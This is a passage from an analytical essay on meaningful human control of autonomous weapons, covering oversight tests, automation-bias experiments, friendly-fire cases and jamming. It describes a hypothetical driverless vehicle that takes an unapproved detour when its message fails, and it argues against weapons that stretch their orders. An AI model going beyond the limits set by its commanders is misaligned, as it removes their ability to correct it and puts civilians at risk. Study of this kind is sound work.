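In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to drop "control" for a different reason. They think it assumes close management over a constant radio link, which an enemy will jam, and that such management wastes the speed for which armies buy autonomous systems. They would rather commanders treat these systems as officers treat subordinates under mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to achieve the purpose.

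In their fictional example, a commander puts an unconscious soldier on a driverless vehicle and sends it to a field hospital by a partly hidden route. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. When its message to the commander fails to get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

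Hepworth and colleagues present this as what a good human subordinate would have done. That is hard to object to for an ambulance, but a weapon is different. Suppose the order is to destroy a missile launcher within a certain five square kilometres, the launcher drives out of the area, and the link is dead. If the machine infers from the order's purpose that it should search a larger area, it overrides the commander's decision when nobody can correct it. The comparison with subordinates is also weaker than it looks, because mission command rests on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that this does not carry over to machines. Setting limits beforehand can fairly be called "command", provided that the limits hold even when the machine has what looks like a good reason to exceed them.

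### Can control be scored?

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, proposed a number. They rate a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state that uses it understands it (*U*), can predict it (*P*), can override it (*O*), has time to intervene (*T*) and can audit it afterwards (*A*). The score is

0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*.

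The pass mark is the total score of a hypothetical system that just meets the minimum on every factor. For override, the minimum is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. For the other four factors, it is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. If *R* is 15 and that probability is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.933, which is about 0.875. Eleven real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system passed with 0.91, but it failed with scores of 0.80 to 0.82 when three copies of a language model rated it from the same instructions.

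Nayak and colleagues admit that very little justifies their weights. They gave override the most weight because the EU's AI Act and the ICRC both stress the ability to stop a system. That is a reason to think override matters, but it doesn't justify a weight of exactly 0.30. They found no published study of the relative weights and no set of cases to fit them to. Their value of *R* = 15 doesn't come from any court, and it is unclear why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how reliable an off switch must be.

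Changing the weights makes no difference for the eleven real operations, because each fell below the minimum on all five factors, but it can change the result in closer cases. For example, a system that gets 0.60 on override and full marks on everything else scores 0.88 overall and passes. If the weight of override rises to 0.45, which is within the range that Nayak and colleagues tried, the system's score drops to 0.82, the pass mark increases to 0.89, and the system fails.

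A panel of experts could choose better-informed weights, but they would still be estimating how far a good log makes up for a bad off switch, and for the people in the building a log doesn't make up for that at all. Nayak and colleagues recognized this problem and advised also checking each factor against its own minimum. But any system that meets every minimum automatically reaches the pass mark, so after those checks the weighted total is unnecessary.

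### A test with four parts

A set of minimum requirements is therefore more promising than a score, and one way to find them is to fix the case of the lamp and the button one defect at a time. The private first needs a clear picture of the target and its surroundings. The picture makes no difference if there is only one second in which to press. Even with a minute, it is useless if the private's orders forbid refusing. The right to refuse, in turn, achieves nothing if the weapon fires anyway or the request goes to the next operator. Once all these defects are fixed, the private can notice a fact about the target, such as a child in the car, and stop the attack because of it. This is the tracking condition applied to one person's decision.

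A human controls an attack, on this test, only if he or she has:

- *information* about the target, its surroundings and the weapon that would reveal a good reason not to attack;
- *time* to consider it;
- *authority to refuse*, in practice as well as on paper;
- *a refusal that takes effect*, so that the attack does not happen.

Most of this is already in the proposals above. Writers most often leave authority unstated, although Article 36 (2015) came close to stating it by insisting that control must be more than pressing a button "when instructed by a computer". Training and testing come under information, because an operator who misunderstands the weapon is misinformed about the attack. Accountability is deliberately left out because it concerns what happens to people afterwards.

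The human decision can come before the last second. A commander can refuse by keeping an autonomous weapon on the ground or by narrowing its limits, but narrower limits work only if the weapon stays within them.

### Three cases

Suppose an operator's screen shows only a map position, the words "enemy vehicle, 91%" and two buttons. The operator has a full minute to decide, may reject any target without giving a reason, and knows that the weapon will not attack a rejected target. This arrangement meets the criteria of time, authority and effect, but it fails on information because the screen would look the same if the vehicle were full of refugees. An operator who approves the attack is in the loop but does not control it.

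Someone might defend the arrangement by pointing to the pilot who bombs a building that others chose. Horowitz and Scharre do allow people to rely on one another's decisions. If an analyst had watched the vehicle for an hour and typed the label, the analyst's knowledge would count, and the two of them together might pass. When software writes the label, nobody in the chain knows anything about this vehicle. The engineers may know how often the label is wrong, which could be enough for warships on an empty sea but is not enough for trucks on a crowded road. (Whether operators use good information when they have it is a question for the experiments on approvers.)

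A commander launches a drone under tight limits. It may attack one type of military radar, within four square kilometres of desert, for fifteen minutes, with two munitions. The commander had all morning to think, saw fresh pictures of the area just before launch, and was free to cancel. A minute after launch, jamming cuts the commander's link to the drone.

The commander passed all four parts at launch. After that, a refusal can no longer stop the attack, so whether the launch decision still governs it depends on whether the facts can change in the next fourteen minutes. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than nine kilometres in that time. If there is no road or settlement within that distance, what the commander knew will almost certainly stay true, and the decision still governs the attack. It would not if the attack took place beside a motorway, or if the drone could stay up for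 six hours or extend its own search.

In the empty desert, the commander is in control on Horowitz and Scharre's account, and also on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's if the drone reliably recognises that radar. Article 36 might agree if it counted both strikes as one attack. Asaro would disagree, because no human decides to start each strike close to the time it happens. They differ on whether a human must be able to respond to facts that arise after launch. If so, nobody fully controls an artillery shell in flight. If not, there must be a limit on how long a judgment made before launch remains valid, and it makes more sense to base that limit on how quickly the surroundings change than on whether a human triggered the strike.

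A supervisor watches fifty drones, each of which finds something to attack every ten minutes on average and attacks unless the supervisor objects. That makes five possible attacks a minute, or twelve seconds for each if the supervisor never looks away. The supervisor has authority, a working veto and perhaps good pictures, but not enough time to judge each attack.

DiNapoli argues that such a supervisor controls the swarm without controlling each drone, because she sees the results and can correct it. He compares her to someone making popcorn, who can't control the individual kernels but can stop the microwave if the popcorn starts to burn. The comparison is fair for the swarm as a whole, but a single attack matters far more than a single kernel. If she needs two minutes to notice that the drones are hitting the wrong targets and halt them, they will have carried out ten attacks by then,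 some of which may have killed people.

Suppose her superiors now require the drones to wait for her approval. This helps in one respect, because the drones hold their fire if she falls behind. Every engagement now has the prior human approval that the strictest rule demands, but she still has only twelve seconds for each if she keeps up. The commander in the desert approved no engagement and lost the link after a minute, but still had more control over two munitions than she has over any strike she approves.

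## Whether a human approver catches errors

The supervisor with twelve seconds for each strike does not control the attacks she approves, but she would still be useful if she stopped some of the bad ones. The main practical argument for mandatory approval is that a machine will sooner or later propose an attack on a school bus or a friendly aircraft, and a human who has to agree to every attack will notice and refuse. Experiments, accident inquiries and recent wars provide some evidence of how often humans do this.

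### Counting the errors

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks and a share *e* of them are wrong, meaning that a well-informed commander would not have wanted them. The human reviewer vetoes a share *c* of the wrong attacks and a share *v* of the right ones. Then 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong attacks go ahead, and the reviewer blocks 1,000 × (1 − *e*) × *v* right ones.

| Reviewer | *e* | *c* | *v* | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Right attacks lost |
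|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 |
| Good, but errors are rare | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 50 |

A high *c* means little without a low *v*, since a reviewer who vetoed everything would catch every error. One who vetoed 5 per cent of proposals at random would stop 5 of the 100 wrong attacks, but also 45 right ones. A reviewer therefore contributes judgment only to the extent that *c* exceeds *v*.

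The poor reviewer in the table stops 20 wrong attacks and 45 right ones. Using this reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is more than 2.25 times as bad as the loss of a right one. Most people would agree that it is if the wrong attack would kill a family and stopping the right one only spares a truck that the army can hit tomorrow. The answer is less obvious if the right attack would have stopped a missile. If only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, the poor reviewer's threshold rises from 2.25 to about 250. The good reviewer's rises from about 0.56 to about 62, even though that reviewer is as accurate as before.

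### What experiments have found

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers *c*. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, raises *v*.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images of places, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them it was fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

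When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 laboratory participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 online participants did so in 67 per cent. Hardly anyone changed an answer after the robot agreed. In the laboratory, 72 per cent of first answers were right, but after a disagreement only 54 per cent of final answers were. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box persuaded people 65 per cent of the time.

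These figures give a rough estimate of *c*. When the robot was wrong, about 72 per cent of the laboratory participants had first answered correctly, and people who heard it disagree kept their answer about 42 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.30, though the true value was probably a little higher because people whose first answer was right were less likely to change it. The same calculation for the online participants gives about 0.21, close to the value for the poor reviewer in the table.

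Participants had some reason to trust the robot. Their confidence averaged only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believes that should usually switch to the robot's answer when it disagrees with theirs. The belief was false, but participants couldn't check it because they never learned whether their answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real target identification and that they did not test soldiers.

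In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by certain features, which gave them something to check advice against. After five practice rounds, participants had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft, with parts of it hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They switched answers 23 per cent of the time. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

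Switching is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. A more basic problem with applying these results to soldiers is that the participants did barely better than chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. In the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5.

The most relevant study so far, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. It focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to the AI's advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets were better at the task, but the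 gap remained after the study adjusted for that. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier.

This result is much more encouraging than the drone simulation, but it does not show that *c* is 0.92. A cadet who first misidentified the aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the AI had no other answer to switch to, and would still have approved a wrong attack. The cadets were also no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some people may have done so because they were sure of their first answer.

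Professionals doing their own work seem harder to mislead than volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, while the four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

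People may also distrust a machine about some things and not others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often refused to accept a robot's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. One called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. This is only slightly reassuring, because targeting software seldom gives advice on whether killing is justified. It supplies a label such as "enemy vehicle", which a reviewer can believe even if they would reject moral advice from a computer.

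### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 22 March a battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and destroyed it. The UK government summary of the inquiry says the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had also failed.

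Hawley, an army psychologist who had led the study of the crews' performance, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the other shootdown happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that "ready" meant "fire" when the batteries were in automatic mode, and one of them fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

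American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that campaign, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced only nine enemy missiles. The two fatal misclassifications therefore amounted to about one in 20,500 friendly flights. When friendly aircraft so greatly outnumber enemy missiles, a classifier can be right about 99.995 per cent of friendly flights and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its engagements. A reviewer needs to know *e*, the share of errors among proposed attacks, and a manufacturer's accuracy figure may be of very little help in estimating it.

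The crews had little reason to expect such errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills, never covered this. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened.

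These cases are stronger evidence about supervision than about approval. The system that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode and needed no further permission to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have been in the loop, since the British summary describes them as deciding whether to engage, but Hawley describes an army that relied on automatic mode. The shootdowns also give no value for *c*, because a count of wrongful engagements leaves out the errors that crews caught.

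### When the human is wrong, and when the human is right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them, but it was climbing at an airliner's speed inside a civilian air corridor. The ship's screens displayed all this correctly, and the crew of at least one other American ship read the same information properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

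Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, which is only part of the explanation. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, and was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of aircraft 4474, but by then the computer had reassigned the number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf and was tracking the airliner under another. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the contact to be an airliner but said nothing, because he assumed the cruiser's better radar gave its crew better information.

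The review calculation counts only wrong attacks that a machine proposes and a human approves, so it leaves out cases like the Vincennes, where the humans came up with the wrong attack themselves. Mandatory human approval does not protect against such errors unless another person, or perhaps a machine, can veto the approver.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, is the usual example of a human who caught an error. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch. The country was already on alert for retaliation because the Soviet military had shot down an airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles the system eventually reported, and ground radar had detected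 nothing. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

Petrov was reporting a warning, not approving an attack, and we can't estimate *c* from one officer on one night. The details of the case are more useful. He could compare the satellite's warning with a second sensor, and he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start that nobody had programmed into the satellite. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and their doctrine was to trust the screen.

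### Lavender and the war with Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

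If the magazine was right, *e* was about 0.10 and *c* was probably very low. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man with a militant's old phone. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the account of a few seconds per target was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. That would change who was responsible for the errors, but it might not raise *c* by much. If commanders have decided that 90 per cent confidence is enough, a reviewer with more time may still have to approve a doubtful target.

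In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as intended and that the people using it might be unable to keep up.

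Officers may still have checked the targets properly despite those totals. If an officer spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 officers. A large headquarters could manage that, and planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. But armed forces buy this software partly to need fewer people, which leaves each remaining person with far more proposals to check. Kahn and colleagues note that, before the war, an American corps using Maven with 20 people had matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

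On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). In late October, when the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

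If Petraeus is right, this attack had the human approval that campaigners demand. A reviewer who checked the proposal against the official record would have found that they agreed, because both were out of date. An extra hour with the same record would not have revealed the error, but a recent photograph might have. It is also unclear whether AI was essential to the mistake, since a human analyst using that record could have proposed the same building.

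### What makes a reviewer better

An approver can stop a wrong attack only if the available information can reveal the error, the approver notices and understands it, and the approver then refuses. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of stopping the attack, *c*, is their product, 0.2. For *c* to reach 0.8 with three equal probabilities, each must be about 0.93. Because the probabilities multiply, excellent training cannot make up for a photograph too old to show the error. At Minab the information seems to have been the weak point. On the Vincennes the officers misread correct data on their screens, and Patriot's doctrine discouraged crews from refusing.

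*Independent information* probably matters most, because without it the reviewer can only repeat the machine's mistake. The reviewer's first impression counts too, if the machine has not already influenced it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. If their laboratory participants had given only their first answer, and any disagreement with the robot had cancelled the attack, they would have caught about 72 per cent of its errors instead of 30. With *e* at 0.10, wrong attacks would fall from about 70 per thousand to 28. But they would also have vetoed 28 per cent of the right attacks, so lost attacks would rise from roughly 100 per thousand to 250. Independence helps more when the reviewer is also good at the task.

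A human approver's ability to catch errors may also weaken over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after it was removed. A reviewer who has spent a year agreeing with the same software may no longer judge independently of it.

*Time* helps partly because people think better with more of it, and partly because new evidence arrives. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have avoided the error without reasoning any better, by waiting until the aircraft turned. (Some incoming weapons leave no time to wait; the discussion of speed covers them.) *Workload* determines how much of the available time each proposal gets. If the software starts to deliver five times as many targets and nobody hires more reviewers, a reviewer who had six minutes per target will have just over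 one.

Training is the most likely explanation for the cadets' better results, but it has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios with surprises. The army added exercises based on the 2003 incidents, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

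*Rare errors* are harder to catch, and better software makes errors rarer. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong and each takes two minutes to review, the reviewer will go through about 33 hours of correct proposals for every bad one. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. So *c* is likely to fall as *e* falls. The total number of wrong attacks may still go down, though the reviewer will deserve less of the credit. A machine that makes one error per thousand proposals and has no reviewer does less harm than one that makes a hundred and has a good reviewer.

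### Better review or none

Defenders of mandatory approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that armies should improve review rather than abolish it. On this view, if reviewers are tired, hurried and badly informed, armies should hire more of them and give them better pictures. The figures in the table support this argument up to a point. Even the poor reviewer reduces wrong attacks from 100 to 80, so removing that reviewer would add 20 wrong attacks if the machine stayed the same.

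A bad reviewer can do more harm than no reviewer if other people rely on the review. Engineers and commanders who believe that a human will catch the mistakes may let the software propose more doubtful targets. With *c* at 0.2, the benefit of review disappears once *e* rises from 0.10 to 0.125, because 125 × 0.8 is 100, the number of wrong attacks that went ahead with no reviewer. Commanders may also use a weapon in places where they would never have used it unsupervised. A commander who would tolerate 20 wrong attacks per thousand, and who assumes that *c* is 0.8 when it is 0.2, will get 80.

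Hawley doubts that better training can solve everything. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. His pessimism is mainly about people who watch a machine that acts by itself, and it should not be applied in full to people who have to approve each attack. An approver has a regular task, and the weapon does not fire if the approver's attention lapses. Hawley's early work on Patriot found automatic mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft, and after 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The Patriot disasters do not much weaken the case for an approver where targets are ambiguous and there is time to check them.

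The American military responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, because software can compare every proposed target with recent images and school registers without lapses in attention, and could have flagged an old record. But if the checking software relies on the same database as the software that proposes targets, it will make the same mistakes, and a human who sees two programs agree will be even less inclined to object.

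An army that wants credit for its human approvers should have to measure *c*. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting headquarters could mix known false targets into its queue, provided that no weapon could fire at them. If reviewers caught 10 out of 50, the best estimate of *c* would be 0.2, with a plausible range from about 0.11 to 0.33. The false targets would have to include errors that cannot be found in the official record, such as a barracks that has become a school. They would also have to be as rare as real errors, or the reviewers would be more alert during the test than they are in war.

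## What human approval costs in speed and effectiveness

Even a reviewer who catches most errors needs time to do so, and some attacks are useless if they come late. The *decision window* is the time between detecting a target and the last moment when attacking it is still useful. The reviewer has to notice the request, understand it, decide, and send the decision to the weapon within this window. If these steps take longer, requiring approval has the same effect as forbidding the attack.

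An attacker may have weeks to approve and carry out a strike on a bridge, but only a few minutes for a lorry on an open road. Defenders usually have the least time, because their targets are flying towards them.

### A missile at 27 kilometres

Suppose a warship's radar is 19 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar first detects the missile when it comes over the horizon, roughly 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 90 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 32 seconds.

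The crew can't use all of that time, because their interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor averages 600 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. That flight takes 5 seconds, so the crew have 75 seconds to fire at the slow missile and 23 seconds for the fast one.

They would also like time for a second shot if the first misses. If they need 3 seconds to see the result, they must fire the first interceptor within 63 seconds against the slow missile and within about 4 seconds against the fast one. They have so little time against the fast missile because the first interceptor has to meet it nearly 10 kilometres out. The interceptor takes 16 seconds to get there, and the missile covers another 14 kilometres in that time.

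Suppose the officer takes 3 seconds to notice the request, 6 to understand it, 4 to decide and 2 to transmit the decision, for a total of 15 seconds. This delay doesn't weaken the defence against the slow missile, but it leaves time for only one shot at the fast one, with no second shot after a miss. If each interceptor has an independent 70 per cent chance of hitting, the fast missile gets through 30 per cent of the time with approval, compared with 9 per cent without it.

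The crew can get back to 9 per cent by firing two interceptors together on one approval, but then they use two for every missile. A crew with time to wait for the first result would use 1.3 on average. A ship with 40 interceptors can therefore deal with 20 missiles instead of about 30, so the officer's 15 seconds reduce its capacity by about a third.

Sometimes extra ammunition can't make up for the delay. If a headland hides the fast missile until it is 10 kilometres away, the crew must fire within about 3 seconds to stop it, so a ship that had to wait for approval would be defenceless against it.

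### How many machines one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple limit on how many robots one person can run. Let *NT* be the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *IT* the time each check takes. One person can then handle about

*NT*/*IT* + 1

robots. If a drone can be alone for 60 seconds and each check takes 15, the answer is five. After checking the first drone, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough to check four others.

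For armed drones that need approval, *NT* is roughly how long each drone flies before it finds something to attack. An operator can handle more drones if the drones find targets less often. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem with their measure: a designer can increase a robot's *NT* just by making it slower.

Five is also an overestimate, because it assumes that the drones never need attention at the same time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time a drone spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Noticing can take from seconds to minutes. With an average wait of 10 seconds, the limit becomes 60/(15 + 10) + 1, or 3.4 drones.

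Cummings and Mitchell tested their model on a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones a person could handle by up to 67 per cent. The cut was still 36 per cent when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, so putting the human on the loop instead of in it does not remove the limit.

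They also cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The operator in the example would be busy all the time with five drones and 60 per cent of the time with three. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models of this kind overestimate what people can handle, partly because people misjudge how long a robot can manage alone.

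### When requests outnumber reviewers

Suppose a headquarters receives one request every 2 seconds on average, and each takes a reviewer 10 seconds to judge. Five reviewers could keep up only if the requests came at perfectly regular intervals and nobody ever paused. In practice requests come in bunches, and reviewers can't use the idle time in a lull to judge requests that haven't arrived yet. The headquarters therefore needs more than five reviewers, and eight to keep each one busy less than about 70 per cent of the time.

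With only four reviewers, 30 requests arrive each minute and 24 are answered. After two minutes, 12 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 30 seconds for its turn. If the decision window is 30 seconds, nearly every approval after that comes too late.

A large headquarters can find eight reviewers, but a frigate may not be able to. More reviewers can handle more requests, but even with a hundred officers, each would still have at most 4 seconds to understand a radar track.

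One remedy is to approve targets in groups. An officer who marks twelve tracks coming in from the sea can approve twelve engagements in little more time than one would take, even under the strictest version of the rule. This is reasonable if the tracks behave alike and nothing else is in that part of the sky. But if one of them is an airliner, the officer is much less likely to notice than if the tracks had appeared one at a time.

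The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, argues that having a human approve every interception in a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian drone designed to destroy incoming drones without human approval for each interception. Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS.

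The argument is convincing for fast missiles, but less so for slow drones. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second and detected at 27 kilometres is nine minutes away. An operator could select it as a target early, and the interceptor could handle the last second by itself.

Suppose 300 such drones arrive in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If selecting each target takes 10 seconds, two reviewers with a good radar picture could handle them all. If a pilot had to steer each interceptor for ten minutes, the defence would need 50 pilots at a time. Most of the saving in staff therefore comes from automating the steering, which a human approval rule allows.

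### Jamming

A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, so they can't receive each other's signals. The operator then can't approve a strike, even if the rules require approval. Hills, distance and an army's own jammers can also cut the link. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said friendly jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

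A drone that loses its link to the operator can abandon the attack, attack a target that a human has already chosen, or choose a target itself. An approval rule forbids only the last of these, so how much it reduces the drone's effectiveness depends on where the link fails. The 2025 study describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses in 10 to 15 seconds. Ukrainian software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average in combat, so the operator has about 700 metres of flight, or 35 seconds, to confirm the target before the link fails. If the drone can finish the attack without the link, the approval rule reduces its effectiveness very little here.

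Russia also has larger jammers that cover much wider areas. If one of them cuts a drone's link 5 kilometres short of any target, the operator has no target to confirm, and the drone is wasted under a rule requiring human approval. A weapon that chooses its own targets is most useful in this situation.

Another way to deal with jamming is to connect the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as it flies. Radio noise does not affect the cable, so the operator keeps control all the way to the target. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had adopted this simpler approach on a large scale and that it proved far more effective than AI targeting. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

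### What the Ukrainian hit rates measure

The 2025 study reports that automatic final approach, in which a drone steers itself into a target its pilot has marked, raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. With VGI-9, a widely used system, the pilot can also deal with jamming earlier in the flight by setting the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

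Automatic steering would help drones follow moving targets. The study mentions signal delays of 2 to 3 seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. A pilot has to guess where the vehicle will be, while software on the drone can follow it without delay. The software also takes less skill to use, and soldiers can learn it in between half an hour and a day.

The hit rates are less certain. They come from interviewees in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct. The interviewees know the subject, but some make the systems, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

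The gain also depends on the pilots. The study gives a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent for most missions with small, cheap drones, and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled operators. Kirichenko (2025) starts from the higher range and reports an improvement to around 80 per cent. An army needs an average of eight drones for each hit at a success rate of 12.5 per cent, 2.5 at 40 per cent, and about 1.3 at 75 per cent. The software therefore makes an ordinary crew about six times as effective and an expert crew about twice.

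Even if the figures are accurate, they measure the improvement from automating the steering, not the effect of requiring human approval. In the Ukrainian military, automatic final approach starts only after the operator has confirmed the target, so these drones comply with an approval rule. Measuring the effect of approval on speed and effectiveness would require comparing drones whose operators confirm each target with drones that choose their own.

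### How far machines choose the target

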